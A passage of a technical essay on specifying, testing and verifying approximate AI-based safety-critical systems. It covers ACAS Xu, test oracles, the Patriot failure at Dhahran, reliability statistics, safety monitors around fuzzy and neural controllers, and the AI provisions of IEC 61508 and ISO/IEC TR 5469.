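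Even these copies are exact only at the grid points. Boniol and colleagues write that ACAS Xu uses the nearest point when a state falls between them, whereas Christensen and colleagues write that the original versions interpolate the costs. The difference can change the advisory. Suppose the costs of "left", "right" and "clear of conflict" are 1, 5 and 2.5 at one point and 5, 1 and 2.5 at the next. Halfway between, the interpolated costs are 3, 3 and 2.5, so the system would choose "clear of conflict", while using the nearest point would give "left" or "right".

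The standards for ACAS Xu date from December 2020, and in 2026 researchers still check every compressed version of its tables against the originals. Christensen and colleagues present their Safety Nets as a demonstration of the method and warn against using them to estimate the size of a certified system. Their version fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second and has 53,792 grid points for each part of the horizontal logic, while the full operating range would need about 1.2 billion per part. The researchers leave for future work a proof that the advisories match between grid points.

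## Specifying and testing a system that is allowed to be approximate

Engineers who compress the ACAS Xu tables can check each advisory against the original tables, but most approximate systems have no such reference. When the fuzzy controller commands braking at 5.5 m/s², a tester can't call it wrong for not being 5.6, because many different commands would stop the car. The tester needs a way to identify commands that would fail to stop it.

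### What counts as a wrong answer

A test oracle is any means of judging whether an output is correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only correct outputs, and complete if it accepts every correct output. Soundness matters more for a safety function, because an unsound oracle can pass dangerous outputs, whereas an incomplete one wastes testers' time on false alarms.

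Testers often don't know the right answer for each input. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) describes partial substitutes, which for the braking controller might be:

- an assertion, or condition that every output must meet, such as a command between 0 and 8 m/s²
- a metamorphic relation, which compares two related runs, such as "never brake less when the obstacle is nearer"
- differential testing, which compares two programs that should agree, such as the controller and a lookup table made from it

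The controller passes all three tests and still hits the obstacle when it starts at 25 m/s. Its output matches the lookup table because the table contains the same fault.

The difficulty is greater for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes their correctness as "distributional rather than point-valued", since the same request can produce different answers that are equally acceptable. An assistant could explain in hundreds of ways how to make a gas leak safe, but any answer that tells the technician to switch on the light first is wrong.

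A tester can start from the harm the system could cause. Kurd and Kelly define a hazardous output of a neural network as one outside a specified set. They accept a network that performs only part of its intended function if engineers can identify and deal with the hazards in that part.

Oracles can be faulty too. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) points out that these faults go undetected because test runs use the oracle without testing it. The paper's remedy adapts mutation testing, in which engineers deliberately add a fault to a program to see whether the tests detect it. A simple check of the braking controller's oracle is to give it a log of a crash. An oracle that only checks that commands are between 0 and 8 m/s² would accept the log.

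### Deriving a tolerance from a stopping distance

Suppose a car brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as its sensors put an obstacle 50 m away. At 25 m/s it needs 39.1 m to stop, and it travels another 5 m if the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. It must therefore start the process at least 44.1 m from the obstacle, so the sensors may overestimate the distance by up to 5.9 m. The same calculation gives very different tolerances in other conditions:

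| Speed (m/s) | Available braking (m/s²) | Distance needed (m) | Largest safe overestimate (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 29.0 | 21.0 |
| 25 | 8 | 44.1 | 5.9 |
| 27 | 8 | 51.0 | None |
| 25 | 6 (wet road) | 57.1 | None |

The requirement "accurate to 5.9 m" is therefore incomplete unless it also states the speed and the road surface. The tolerance applies only to overestimates of the distance. An underestimate makes the car brake early, which can't cause this collision but might cause one with the car behind, so underestimates need their own limit. An average error of 2 m would not satisfy the requirement if one reading in a hundred were 10 m too long.

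The same calculation determines how early a network must detect an obstacle. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) requires the network's confidence to become high and stable while the car is still further from the obstacle than its stopping distance. A sudden drop in confidence after that might make the car release its brakes.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) derives a tolerance measured in missed images, or frames. In its example, a simulated car approaches a stationary one at 40 km/h and plans to brake gently, at 2.01 m/s², and stop 4 m short. A laser scanner checks for the stationary car ten times a second. If the software stops detecting that car, the simulated car may stop braking and even accelerate.

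An interruption in detection is most dangerous when the car is 19.65 m from the object and has slowed to about 7.9 m/s. If the car then accelerates as hard as it can for 0.48 seconds, or about five frames, it reaches 9.4 m/s with about 15.5 m left, which is almost exactly the distance it needs for an emergency stop. The software also keeps tracking an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash takes at least 14 missed frames. The approach lasts up to 55 frames, and the detector can miss any 13 of them without causing this crash.

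This gives the tester an oracle that doesn't count harmless mistakes as failures, such as missing a car in the next street or missing a single frame. But the number 14 depends on the brakes, the speed limit and the tracker. If another team shortened the tracker's memory from nine frames to three, the tolerance would fall from 13 misses to seven, even with the same detector.

### Errors passed down a chain

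Most systems have several stages, and each can enlarge the errors it receives. Suppose three stages can multiply an error by at most 2, 1.5 and 3, which are called their Lipschitz constants. An input error of 0.1 can then grow to at most 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.9. The usual final error may be much smaller than 0.9, because the stages' worst cases may never coincide.

Testing each stage separately can miss errors that grow from one stage to the next. If three teams each test their stage with an input error of 0.1 and accept an output error of up to 0.3, all three stages pass. Together, though, they can turn an input error of 0.1 into 0.9, three times the limit. To keep the final error within 0.3, the designer has to limit the input error to 0.3 ÷ 9, or about 0.033. The stages must also add almost no error of their own, since an extra 0.05 from the first stage can grow to 0.225 by the end.

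A threshold has no such multiplier. If the last stage applies the brakes fully when its input exceeds 1, an input of 0.999999 produces no braking and an input of 1.000001 produces full braking. An even smaller difference between inputs could have the same effect.

Thresholds also limit what engineers can infer from a successful test. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will almost certainly hold 30. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that engineers can't make such inferences about software, because it fails under specific combinations of events and there is no identifiable stress they could raise beyond its normal level.

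A tester can still specify a decision by allowing either action within a band of probabilities. For example, the boiler-room valve might have to close when the correct leak probability is above 0.001 and stay open when it is below 0.0002. At the costs assumed earlier, choosing the worse action within this band adds, on average, at most the cost of one needless shut-off. A controller with a threshold of 0.0005 meets the requirement if its calculated probability is always within a factor of two of the correct one. The controller that ignores the shared sampling line fails because it calculates 0.00011 when the correct probability is 0.00106.

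### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery protecting the area did not engage the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report to Congress by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to a rounding error in the battery's measurement of time.

After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer calculated a "range gate", the region where the missile should appear next. It then ignored everything outside that region. The calculation used the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection. The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, which the computer converted into a number with a fractional part. But one tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's registers held only 24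 bits. The conversion therefore lost just under a ten-millionth of a second per tick, and the loss grew for as long as the battery ran:

| Hours of running | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The target's speed multiplied the timing error, so each second of error shifted the range gate by about 2,000 m in these figures. The edge of the gate acted as a threshold, and project officials told GAO that the system would not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent or more. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

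The Army had enough information to derive a tolerance. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, it would reach 50 percent after about 20 hours. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so a rule to restart it every few hours would have kept the error small.

Nobody did that calculation at the time. Army officials assumed that no crews ran their batteries for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February and five days later warned users about "very long run times" without specifying a length. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

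The designers expected the Patriot to stay in one place for only a few hours and to face aircraft flying at up to about Mach 2, while a Scud flies at about Mach 5. The system could have passed a test under the original conditions despite the rounding error. US commanders decided against attaching portable data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis did use recorders, and found the shift that way.

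### Three misses in a row

A detector that misses 1 percent of images may be good enough if the car is in danger only after three misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If whatever causes the first miss also causes the next two, the chance is one in a hundred. If the misses are only partly dependent, so that each one makes the next 50 percent likely, the chance is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, which is still 2,500 times the figure for independent misses.

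Salay and colleagues assumed that misses in different frames were independent when they calculated the chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames. Their detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 percent of 1,479 ordinary frames, and they raised this rate to 6.7 percent to allow for sampling error. At that rate, the chance is about 1 in 90,000. In crowded scenes the detector missed 4.5 percent, but they had only 67 such frames, so the allowance for sampling error raised the rate to 11 percent and the chance of 14 or more misses to about 1 in 500.

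Combining both kinds of scene gave a limit of about 1 in 10,000 per approach, and almost nine-tenths of that came from the crowded scenes. Most of the estimated risk therefore reflects a shortage of test data, which the team could reduce by collecting more frames. The assumption of independence is harder to fix. The researchers concede that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If one stationary car in 1,000 were of a kind the detector never recognised, the risk per approach would be at least 1 in 1,000, ten times their limit.

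The miss rate can be the wrong thing to specify. In simulations for *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), cars following another vehicle avoided more collisions as the detection rate rose to about 75 percent, but further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more.

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, limit the collision rate without assuming that the detector's misses are independent. The chance of missing an obstacle in every image can never exceed the chance of missing it in the image where the detector does best. If that chance is below 0.001 and the car meets fewer than one obstacle per 100 km, it will average fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. If misses were independent, three images with a miss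 rate of 0.1 each would give the same result. The cautious method therefore requires a miss rate 100 times lower on the best image, but a tester can check that requirement. For a target of one collision per million kilometres, they calculate that about 16,000 images and 26,500 km of road data would probably be enough if the true rates were half the permitted ones.

Adding different kinds of sensor reduces some of the dependence between sensor failures, since sunlight that blinds a camera leaves radar unaffected. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes faults that redundancy doesn't cover. A calibration error can shift the position of everything a sensor reports while the sensor still appears to work normally, and a software delay can corrupt the data before the system combines data from different sensors. Dependence is also hard to measure because, as *Safety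 integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes, engineers would have to estimate it from rare failures.

Separately written programs have the same weakness. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider three versions of a program that each fail once in a million runs and vote on the output. If the versions run once a second and fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of a failure within an hour could be as high as about 1 in 100. They cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program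 fail is more likely to make another's fail. Littlewood and colleagues called claims of extremely high reliability based on complete independence "not believable".

### How much testing a claim needs

If a system fails on a proportion p of demands, the chance that it gets through n independent demands without failing is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, or roughly e<sup>−pn</sup>. This falls to 5 percent when n is about 3 ÷ p, so about 30,000 demands without a failure support a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence. The 95 percent describes the test, which a system with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass only 5 percent of the time. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 demands in total to support the same claim.

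By the same arithmetic, demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one system, or 342 years for 1,000 copies running in parallel. Civil aviation uses this target for catastrophic failures. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

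Correcting faults as testing finds them takes too long to reach very high reliability. Butler and Finelli considered a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 after a few corrections. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, and finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years. The common faults show up first, and the rare ones that remain take longer to find. In the command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the expected time to the next failure grew more slowly than the total testing time, which was 22 times as long after 40 failures and 70 times as long after 130.

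Slow systems are easier to test. By Butler and Finelli's formula, a controller that makes one decision an hour, such as the one in the boiler room, would need about 32 years of testing for the same ten-hour target if each test took a tenth of a second. A hundred computers could do that in four months, but the simulated readings would have to resemble real ones. If the simulator treated the two gas sensors as independent, the tests would never include a blocked sampling line, however many were run.

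Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but thought that trust in the oracle then becomes one of the limits. If the oracle misses half of all failures, the tester needs twice as many demands. If it wrongly rejects one good output in 1,000, a run of 30,000 demands produces about 30 false alarms for someone to investigate. Both kinds of error are more likely when many outputs are acceptable.

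Approximate systems also make it harder to count demands. The tester should count an approach to a stationary car as one demand, because its 55 frames are not independent. A claim based on 30,000 demands would then need 30,000 approaches, or up to 1.65 million frames.

The standards recognise the problem but do not solve it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, while another part of the standard says that such techniques can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

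### Adding evidence from before the test

The calculations so far use only the test results. Littlewood and Strigini showed that an observer who starts out knowing nothing, and then sees 1,000 hours without a failure, should put the chance of another 1,000 at only 50 percent. To believe after a 1,000-hour test that the typical time to failure is a million hours, an observer essentially has to believe it beforehand.

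Some researchers have since tried to justify such prior beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that good development practice and proofs give evidence for the "probability of perfection", the chance that a system contains no relevant fault at all. Suppose engineers can justify a 90 percent probability of perfection for a controller, which then handles 10,000 demands without failing. The chance that it fails on the next demand is at most about 4 in a million, however often a fault would make it fail. The worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once in 10,000 demands. A more common fault would probably have appeared in the test, and a rarer one is less likely to cause a failure on the next demand. With a prior probability of 50 percent, the limit rises to about 28 in a million.

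The 90 percent figure is the weak point. A developer might support it by citing ten earlier projects, all successful and all built by the same method. An observer with no other knowledge would then put the next project's probability of success at 11/12, or 92 percent, under a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper. But this assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and that somebody knows the old ones were free of dangerous faults.

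This kind of evidence also suits exact systems better than approximate ones. A detector that misses 5 percent of frames could be called perfect only in the sense that it never misses 14 frames in one approach, and it might miss that many the first time an unusual car appears.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines what follows from an expert's partial confidence in a claim. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a company that only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. This is compatible with the earlier papers, since Littlewood and Strigini had argued that the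 limit depends on the system and the evidence, and complained that readers had credited them with fixed limits such as 1 in 10,000.

### What a proof can cover

Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input, instead of testing a sample of them. A verifier, such as the Z3 solver that checked the pendulum controller, returns a proof of the property, an input that violates it, or no answer if it runs out of time.

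The simplest way to verify a neural network is to pass ranges through it instead of single numbers. Many networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose one unit receives x, another receives x − 1, and the network subtracts the second output from the first. If x lies between 2 and 4, the first output lies between 2 and 4 and the second between 1 and 3, so the method gives a range of −1 to 3 for the result. The true result is always 1, because both outputs depend on the same x. The method treats them as independent, but here the error is on the safe side because it makes the range too wide.

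Splitting the inputs narrows the range. If the verifier divides the interval from 2 to 4 into four equal parts, it gets a result between 0.5 and 1.5 for each, which proves that the output is always positive. But the number of combinations multiplies with each extra input, so practical verifiers split only where they need to, and they can still fail on large networks.

Recent verification results, such as Boniol and colleagues' 2026 check of the ACAS Xu tables, mostly concern systems with few inputs. An image has thousands of inputs, but the greater obstacle is specifying the property to verify. Nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian, so a verifier can't prove that a network detects every pedestrian.

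Researchers therefore often prove a narrower property, that small changes to one image don't change its label. Suppose the raw score for "pedestrian" exceeds the next highest by 2, and this lead can change by at most 50 times the largest change in any pixel's brightness, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The label then stays the same if every pixel changes by less than 0.04, which is about 10 of the 255 steps in a standard digital image. The proof doesn't cover fog, a different pedestrian or the same one a metre to the left. It also doesn't show that the label is right. If the network labels a pedestrian as a vehicle with the same lead, the same calculation proves that changes this small won't correct the error.

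Proofs can also contain mistakes, and Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Better tools can reduce such errors, but the two had earlier identified a more fundamental limit. A proof applies only to a formal description of the product and its surroundings. A proof that the Patriot's range gate would find its target could have been valid for exact arithmetic but left out the rounding. At Warsaw, the spoilers met their specification, but the aircraft still overran the runway.

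A correct proof can still be useful in such cases, because engineers have to state its assumptions. If the proof of a braking rule assumes a dry road, the car needs some way to detect a wet one and slow down before it meets an obstacle.

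## Keeping uncertain inference from having the last word on safety

When engineers can't show by testing or proof that an approximate system is safe enough, they can try to arrange the equipment so that a wrong conclusion does no harm on its own. For example, if the boiler-room controller misjudges a leak, a simpler device still closes the valve when gas reaches a dangerous concentration.

### The York mailing list

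In the autumn of 2000, Ken Frith asked the University of York's mailing list on safety-critical systems how anyone could give satisfactory assurance for a system that keeps changing itself as it learns. The discussion lasted about four days and touched on an American experiment with automated highways. Harper passed on the advice that Frith, Neil Hudson, Mike Ellims and Peter Ladkin had put together for engineers who had to build AI into a system at that time:

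1. Redesign the system without the AI.
2. If the customer won't allow that, isolate the AI or interlock it with conventional components, guided by an ordinary hazard analysis of the whole system.
3. If that is impossible too, withdraw from the project.

Ladkin based the case for withdrawing on professional codes, such as that of the British Computer Society, which he read as obliging engineers to tell a customer when nobody yet knows how to do what the customer wants. If every safety analyst followed such a code, he wrote, the customer would "either have to give up, or face jail".

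The case for isolation rests on Ellims's point that software inside a machine creates a hazard only through its effects on the outside world. Engineers can therefore look for ways to block those effects even if they can't prove the software correct.

Harper accepted research prototypes that stay well away from the public, but told anyone planning to test self-driving cars on public roads to "think long and hard" first. Uber's test car in Tempe was part of such a trial.

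Redesigning a system to work without AI is sometimes easier than it looks. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) give the example of a car that has to stay in its lane in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*. The car can follow a cable under the road, using a few lines of ordinary code, instead of recognising painted lines in a camera image. This replaces an uncertain inference with a measurement, but it works only on roads that have the cable.

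### Advice beside a separate shutdown

The mildest form of isolation is to show the AI's conclusions to people and leave the safety function to other equipment. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system in which an AI model predicts how leaked hydrogen will spread and shows its predictions to operators, while an independent emergency shutdown system runs on conventional logic. The model can keep learning in service because the shutdown doesn't depend on it.

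In the boiler room, a program could tell a technician where gas has probably gathered, while a simple switch closes the valve at a fixed concentration, whatever the program concludes. The switch limits the leak, but it doesn't protect the technician from bad advice about the gas already in the room. If the display shows the alcove as clear, the technician may walk in without a handheld meter. A designer who calls such a program advisory should find out how people use its advice and whether they have stopped doing their own checks.

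### A monitor that limits the command

A program that controls equipment directly needs a stricter arrangement. A safety monitor can check each command before it reaches the machine and replace any that would be unsafe. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, calls this a safety cage.

The fuzzy braking controller can serve as an example. Let d be the distance to the obstacle and v the car's speed. Full braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in v² ÷ 16 metres, so the spare distance is

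h = d − v² ÷ 16.

The car can still stop in time as long as h is not negative. If it brakes at b m/s², the spare distance shrinks at a rate of

v(1 − b ÷ 8).

With full braking this rate is zero, so the car keeps whatever spare distance it has. Gentler braking uses some up. The monitor could wait until h reaches zero and then order full braking, but a smoother rule is to limit the rate of shrinkage to h metres per second. That requires braking of at least

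8(1 − h ÷ v).

Control engineers call h a barrier function. Many times a second, the monitor measures d and v, works out the minimum braking, and sends the brakes either that or the fuzzy command, whichever is greater:

| Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Spare distance (m) | Fuzzy command (m/s²) | Minimum (m/s²) | Command sent (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 40 | 25.9 | 5.5 | None | 5.5 |
| 25 | 60 | 20.9 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
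| 25 | 50 | 10.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 25 | 40 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

A car travelling at 25 m/s that detects an obstacle 40 m ahead hits it at 8.5 m/s without the monitor, but stops a few centimetres short with it. The fuzzy rules are still wrong, but the monitor prevents them from causing this crash. The same monitor would work if a neural network replaced the rules, and engineers would have to verify only two short formulas.

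The formulas assume that the brakes respond at once and the road is dry. With a response delay of 0.2 seconds, an obstacle that appears at 40 m is too close for any monitor to help. On a wet road that limits braking to 6 m/s², a car travelling at 25 m/s cannot stop within 50 m, but a monitor that assumed 8 m/s² would calculate 10.9 m of spare distance.

A designer can make the monitor assume the worst road conditions, but then it will interfere more often on dry roads. ISO/IEC warn that simple limits can inhibit an AI component so much that its behaviour just mimics the limiter. Winther and Fredriksen similarly complain that monitors checking an AI's output discard anything outside their rules, including commands better than a conventional program's.

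The monitor must also be independent of what it monitors. According to an assessors' guide from CASS (2023), the second edition of IEC 61508 treats software that carries out both safety functions and other functions as safety-related throughout, unless the designers show that the functions are independent. If the safety functions have different SILs, all the software must meet the highest. For example, if a SIL 3 monitor shared a processor with a neural network that had a SIL 1 task, and the network could overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its processor time, the network would have to meet SIL 3 as well.

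### Switching to a simpler controller

A monitor can also transfer control from the AI to a simpler program. Winther and Fredriksen apply this to plants that already have a working control program. The monitor sits upstream of the AI and checks the state of the plant instead of the AI's commands. In every control cycle, it selects whether the AI or the existing program will command the next cycle. This gives the AI more freedom than a check on each command, because the monitor intervenes only when the plant approaches a limit.

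Some plants also have an independent safety function, such as the trip system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. For these plants, Winther and Fredriksen regard the AI's mistakes as mainly a matter of reliability, since the worst outcome should be a needless shutdown. I think this slightly understates the risk. Suppose the trip system fails on 1 in 100 demands. If the old program made one genuine demand a year, there would be an accident about once in 100 years. If the AI lets the plant drift into danger once a month, that rises to about once in eight years. The monitor and the old program therefore matter for safety here too, because they keep demands on the trip system rare.

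Without an independent safety function, the designers have to show that the monitor hands control to the old program before the plant enters an unsafe state, that the old program can avoid that state from wherever it takes over, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old program fail.

The old program's good service record is weak evidence that it can recover from any situation in which it takes over. Suppose it has driven a car safely for years, never braking harder than 4 m/s². At that rate it needs 78 m to stop from 25 m/s, which was safe because it always kept a long gap to the car in front. If an AI follows at 45 m and then hands over in an emergency, the old program has to start from a shorter gap than it ever left when it was driving.

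Winther and Fredriksen say the method's viability depends on how fast the system can change state. A tank of liquid that warms by a degree an hour gives the monitor plenty of time.

The monitor can also check for signs that the AI may be unreliable in the current situation, such as unfamiliar inputs. ISO/IEC note that simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to find gaps in the training data. For example, if a camera network was trained on clear nights and foggy days but never on a foggy night, the brightness and visibility on a foggy night would each be within the range of the training data, although the combination is new. The monitor could also use the network's own confidence as a trigger, but a network can have high confidence in a wrong answer.

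### The Sendai subway

On the subway line that opened in Sendai, Japan, in 1987, a fuzzy controller drove the trains while a separate automatic train control system enforced the speed limits. Seiji Yasunobu and Shoji Miyamoto of Hitachi developed the fuzzy driving method, which predicted the effect of the available power and brake settings and scored the results for qualities such as comfort, energy use and stopping accuracy.

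Suppose the limit on a stretch of track is 60 km/h and a bad fuzzy rule keeps the power on. Once the train exceeds 60 km/h, the protection system applies the brakes. It only compares the train's speed with the limit, so it works the same way whatever caused the fuzzy controller's mistake. If another train is on the track ahead, the limit falls in steps to zero, so the same comparison also prevents a collision.

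This means the fuzzy rules mainly affect the quality of the ride. A poor decision might jolt standing passengers or stop the train with its doors out of line with the platform. Those mistakes can hurt people, but they are much less serious than running into another train. A good safety record on such a line is evidence that the driving system and the protection are safe together, but only weak evidence that fuzzy control is safe by itself.

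Railways suit this arrangement unusually well because the track fixes the train's path, equipment along the line can detect other trains, and stopping is usually safe. A car on an ordinary street has none of these advantages.

### When the monitor has to recognise a pedestrian

The braking monitor uses the distance to the obstacle without checking it. If that distance comes from a camera network that has missed a pedestrian, the monitor calculates plenty of spare distance and lets the car drive on.

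Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car can avoid collisions with radar or a laser scanner and simple rules. This works best for a solid object directly ahead, because the monitor doesn't need to know what the object is. In Tempe, the woman was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car would have had to brake at 6.8 m/s² to stop in time. A monitor that braked for anything in the lane might have stopped the car with about 30 cm to spare, assuming a 0.2-second brake delay and then braking at 8 m/s².

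The same rule would make the car brake as hard as possible for a drifting plastic bag, and Uber had held back its braking because it feared such false alarms. To brake earlier and more gently, the monitor would have had to predict that the woman would keep walking into the lane, which is itself an uncertain inference. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, adds that Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking was switched off in favour of Uber's own system.

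A monitor may also have to act before anything is in the lane. The car should slow down for a child waiting at the kerb, but not for every lamp post. To tell the difference, the monitor needs something like the camera network it is supposed to check.

Designers can give the monitor a second network, but the two may miss the same pedestrian, since misses are often correlated. ISO/IEC accept AI in a monitor if the designers justify its independence from the main system. To make the two more independent, ISO/IEC suggest using different teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. They also suggest using simulations to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common cause of failure, but this is weak evidence because a simulation can reveal only the shared failures that its conditions trigger.

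Limiting a car's speed can reduce its need to recognise objects. At 5 m/s, it stops in under 2 m once the brakes take hold, so a slow shuttle can wait until an object is very close and then stop, whatever the object is. It will sometimes stop for a plastic bag, but gentle braking is enough at that speed and passengers may put up with the delay. A car on a motorway can't use this approach.

### Safe AI or safe use of AI

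At the 2025 European Safety and Reliability conference (ESREL), Winther and Fredriksen argued that researchers put too much effort into making AI itself safe. Testing alone can't provide enough evidence, so engineers have to restrict which AI techniques they use, control what the AI learns, or reject some of its outputs. Each option gives up some of the performance that made AI attractive. Designers could instead assure the equipment around the AI and treat the AI as a black box, so the AI could keep learning in service.

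They also point out that people usually want AI for reasons other than safety. Adaptive cruise control, for example, can use AI to make the drive smoother while a separate system handles collision avoidance.

One objection is that the difficult problem has moved to the collision-avoidance system. Winther and Fredriksen concede that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, and mention autonomous driving. They write that "we are stuck" if nobody can assure the AI in such a case, whereas the engineers on the York mailing list would have told them to withdraw.

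The paper's argument is strongest where a simple instrument can measure the danger, such as gas concentration, pressure or the speed of a train. Many industrial plants are like this, and their designers would gain little from trying to certify a neural network. The argument is much weaker where the equipment has to recognise the danger first. The paper also leaves out how people interact with AI, so it doesn't cover technicians who trust the display.

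### "Not recommended" in IEC 61508

The second edition of IEC 61508 (2010) mentions AI in a table of software design techniques. Braband and Schäbe report in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the entry covers "artificial intelligence / fault correction" and marks it "NR", or not recommended, for SIL 2 to SIL 4.

The course text *Functional safety and IEC 61508* states that the 2010 edition of the standard does not permit AI. This is not quite a ban, because designers may use a technique marked "NR" if they justify it, according to the text's own key to the tables.

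The entry also covers less than it appears to. The standard describes AI that forecasts faults, corrects them or supports maintenance and supervision. Braband and Schäbe argue that the objection is to a control system that responds unpredictably to its own faults. On their reading, the entry doesn't apply to AI that does the controlling, such as a fuzzy braking controller, because that AI is a feature of the system and not a reaction to a fault. According to ISO/IEC, the entry is under review.

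The standard's general requirements are a bigger obstacle for a neural network. According to CASS, a software safety requirement at any SIL must be precise, unambiguous and testable. The braking controller can meet this condition, because it can be required to stop before the obstacle whenever braking at 8 m/s² is enough. For a camera network, ISO/IEC consider the goal of detecting every pedestrian on the road and ask how anyone could define all the cases, such as a person in a wheelchair.

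Braband and Schäbe propose treating the network's errors statistically. An assessor would allocate part of the SIL's allowance for random dangerous failures to the network. For example, a SIL 2 function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. If the network gets half of that allowance and judges ten approaches to obstacles an hour, it must make a dangerous error in fewer than 1 in 20 million approaches.

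The target is clear, but the network's errors are systematic, so the failure rate depends on which images the car encounters. Braband and Schäbe accept that the figures hold only if every copy of the system operates in an environment similar to the one it learned from. They also doubt that service experience can supply the evidence, since it would take 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. They conclude that assessors have to examine the model itself.

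### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469, which ISO and IEC published in January 2024, sorts AI in two ways. The technology class depends on whether engineers know how to assure the technique:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review it with existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that fill the gap.
- Class III: nobody knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.

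The usage level depends on what the AI does. At level A1 it can make decisions automatically within a safety-related system, while at A2 it has a lesser role there, such as diagnosis. Levels B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use only during development. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. At level D, segregation prevents it from having any effect on the safety function.

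In the standards, level D corresponds to the York advice to isolate the AI. At this level, existing standards are enough, even for a class III technique, and the AI may learn in service. At every other level, TR 5469 allows learning only during development. The designers of the hydrogen system chose level D for their predictions. Their shutdown system would probably satisfy it, though I would want to know how operators behave before accepting that the predictions have no effect on safety.

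A fuzzy controller with a few handwritten rules probably belongs in class I. Ladkin, an engineer who took part in the 2000 debate, writes that standard methods can verify most software based on symbolic AI (explicit rules and logic), but not machine learning. A fuzzy system with hundreds of rules and numbers tuned by a search program is harder to place. Engineers can read its rules, but the numbers come from data, so class II may fit better.

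A neural network has parts in different classes. ISO/IEC put the program libraries that do its arithmetic in class I and say that the trained model is more likely to be in class II or III. Running a class III model on hardware that meets a SIL doesn't change the model's class.

Ladkin's more basic criticism of TR 5469 concerns its architecture, which separates a model that holds the knowledge, which he calls an oracle, from a conventional algorithm that consults it. In experiments from the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 whose neural network adjusted the conventional controller's commands and kept adapting in flight. Ladkin argues that this kind of adaptive control doesn't fit the architecture because the part that learns also sends commands to the aircraft, so an engineer couldn't put the model in one class and the algorithm in another.

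### Which documents apply now

As of December 2026, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 still applies because the third edition has not been published. Under the draft BSI posted, developers of class II systems will also need ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469.

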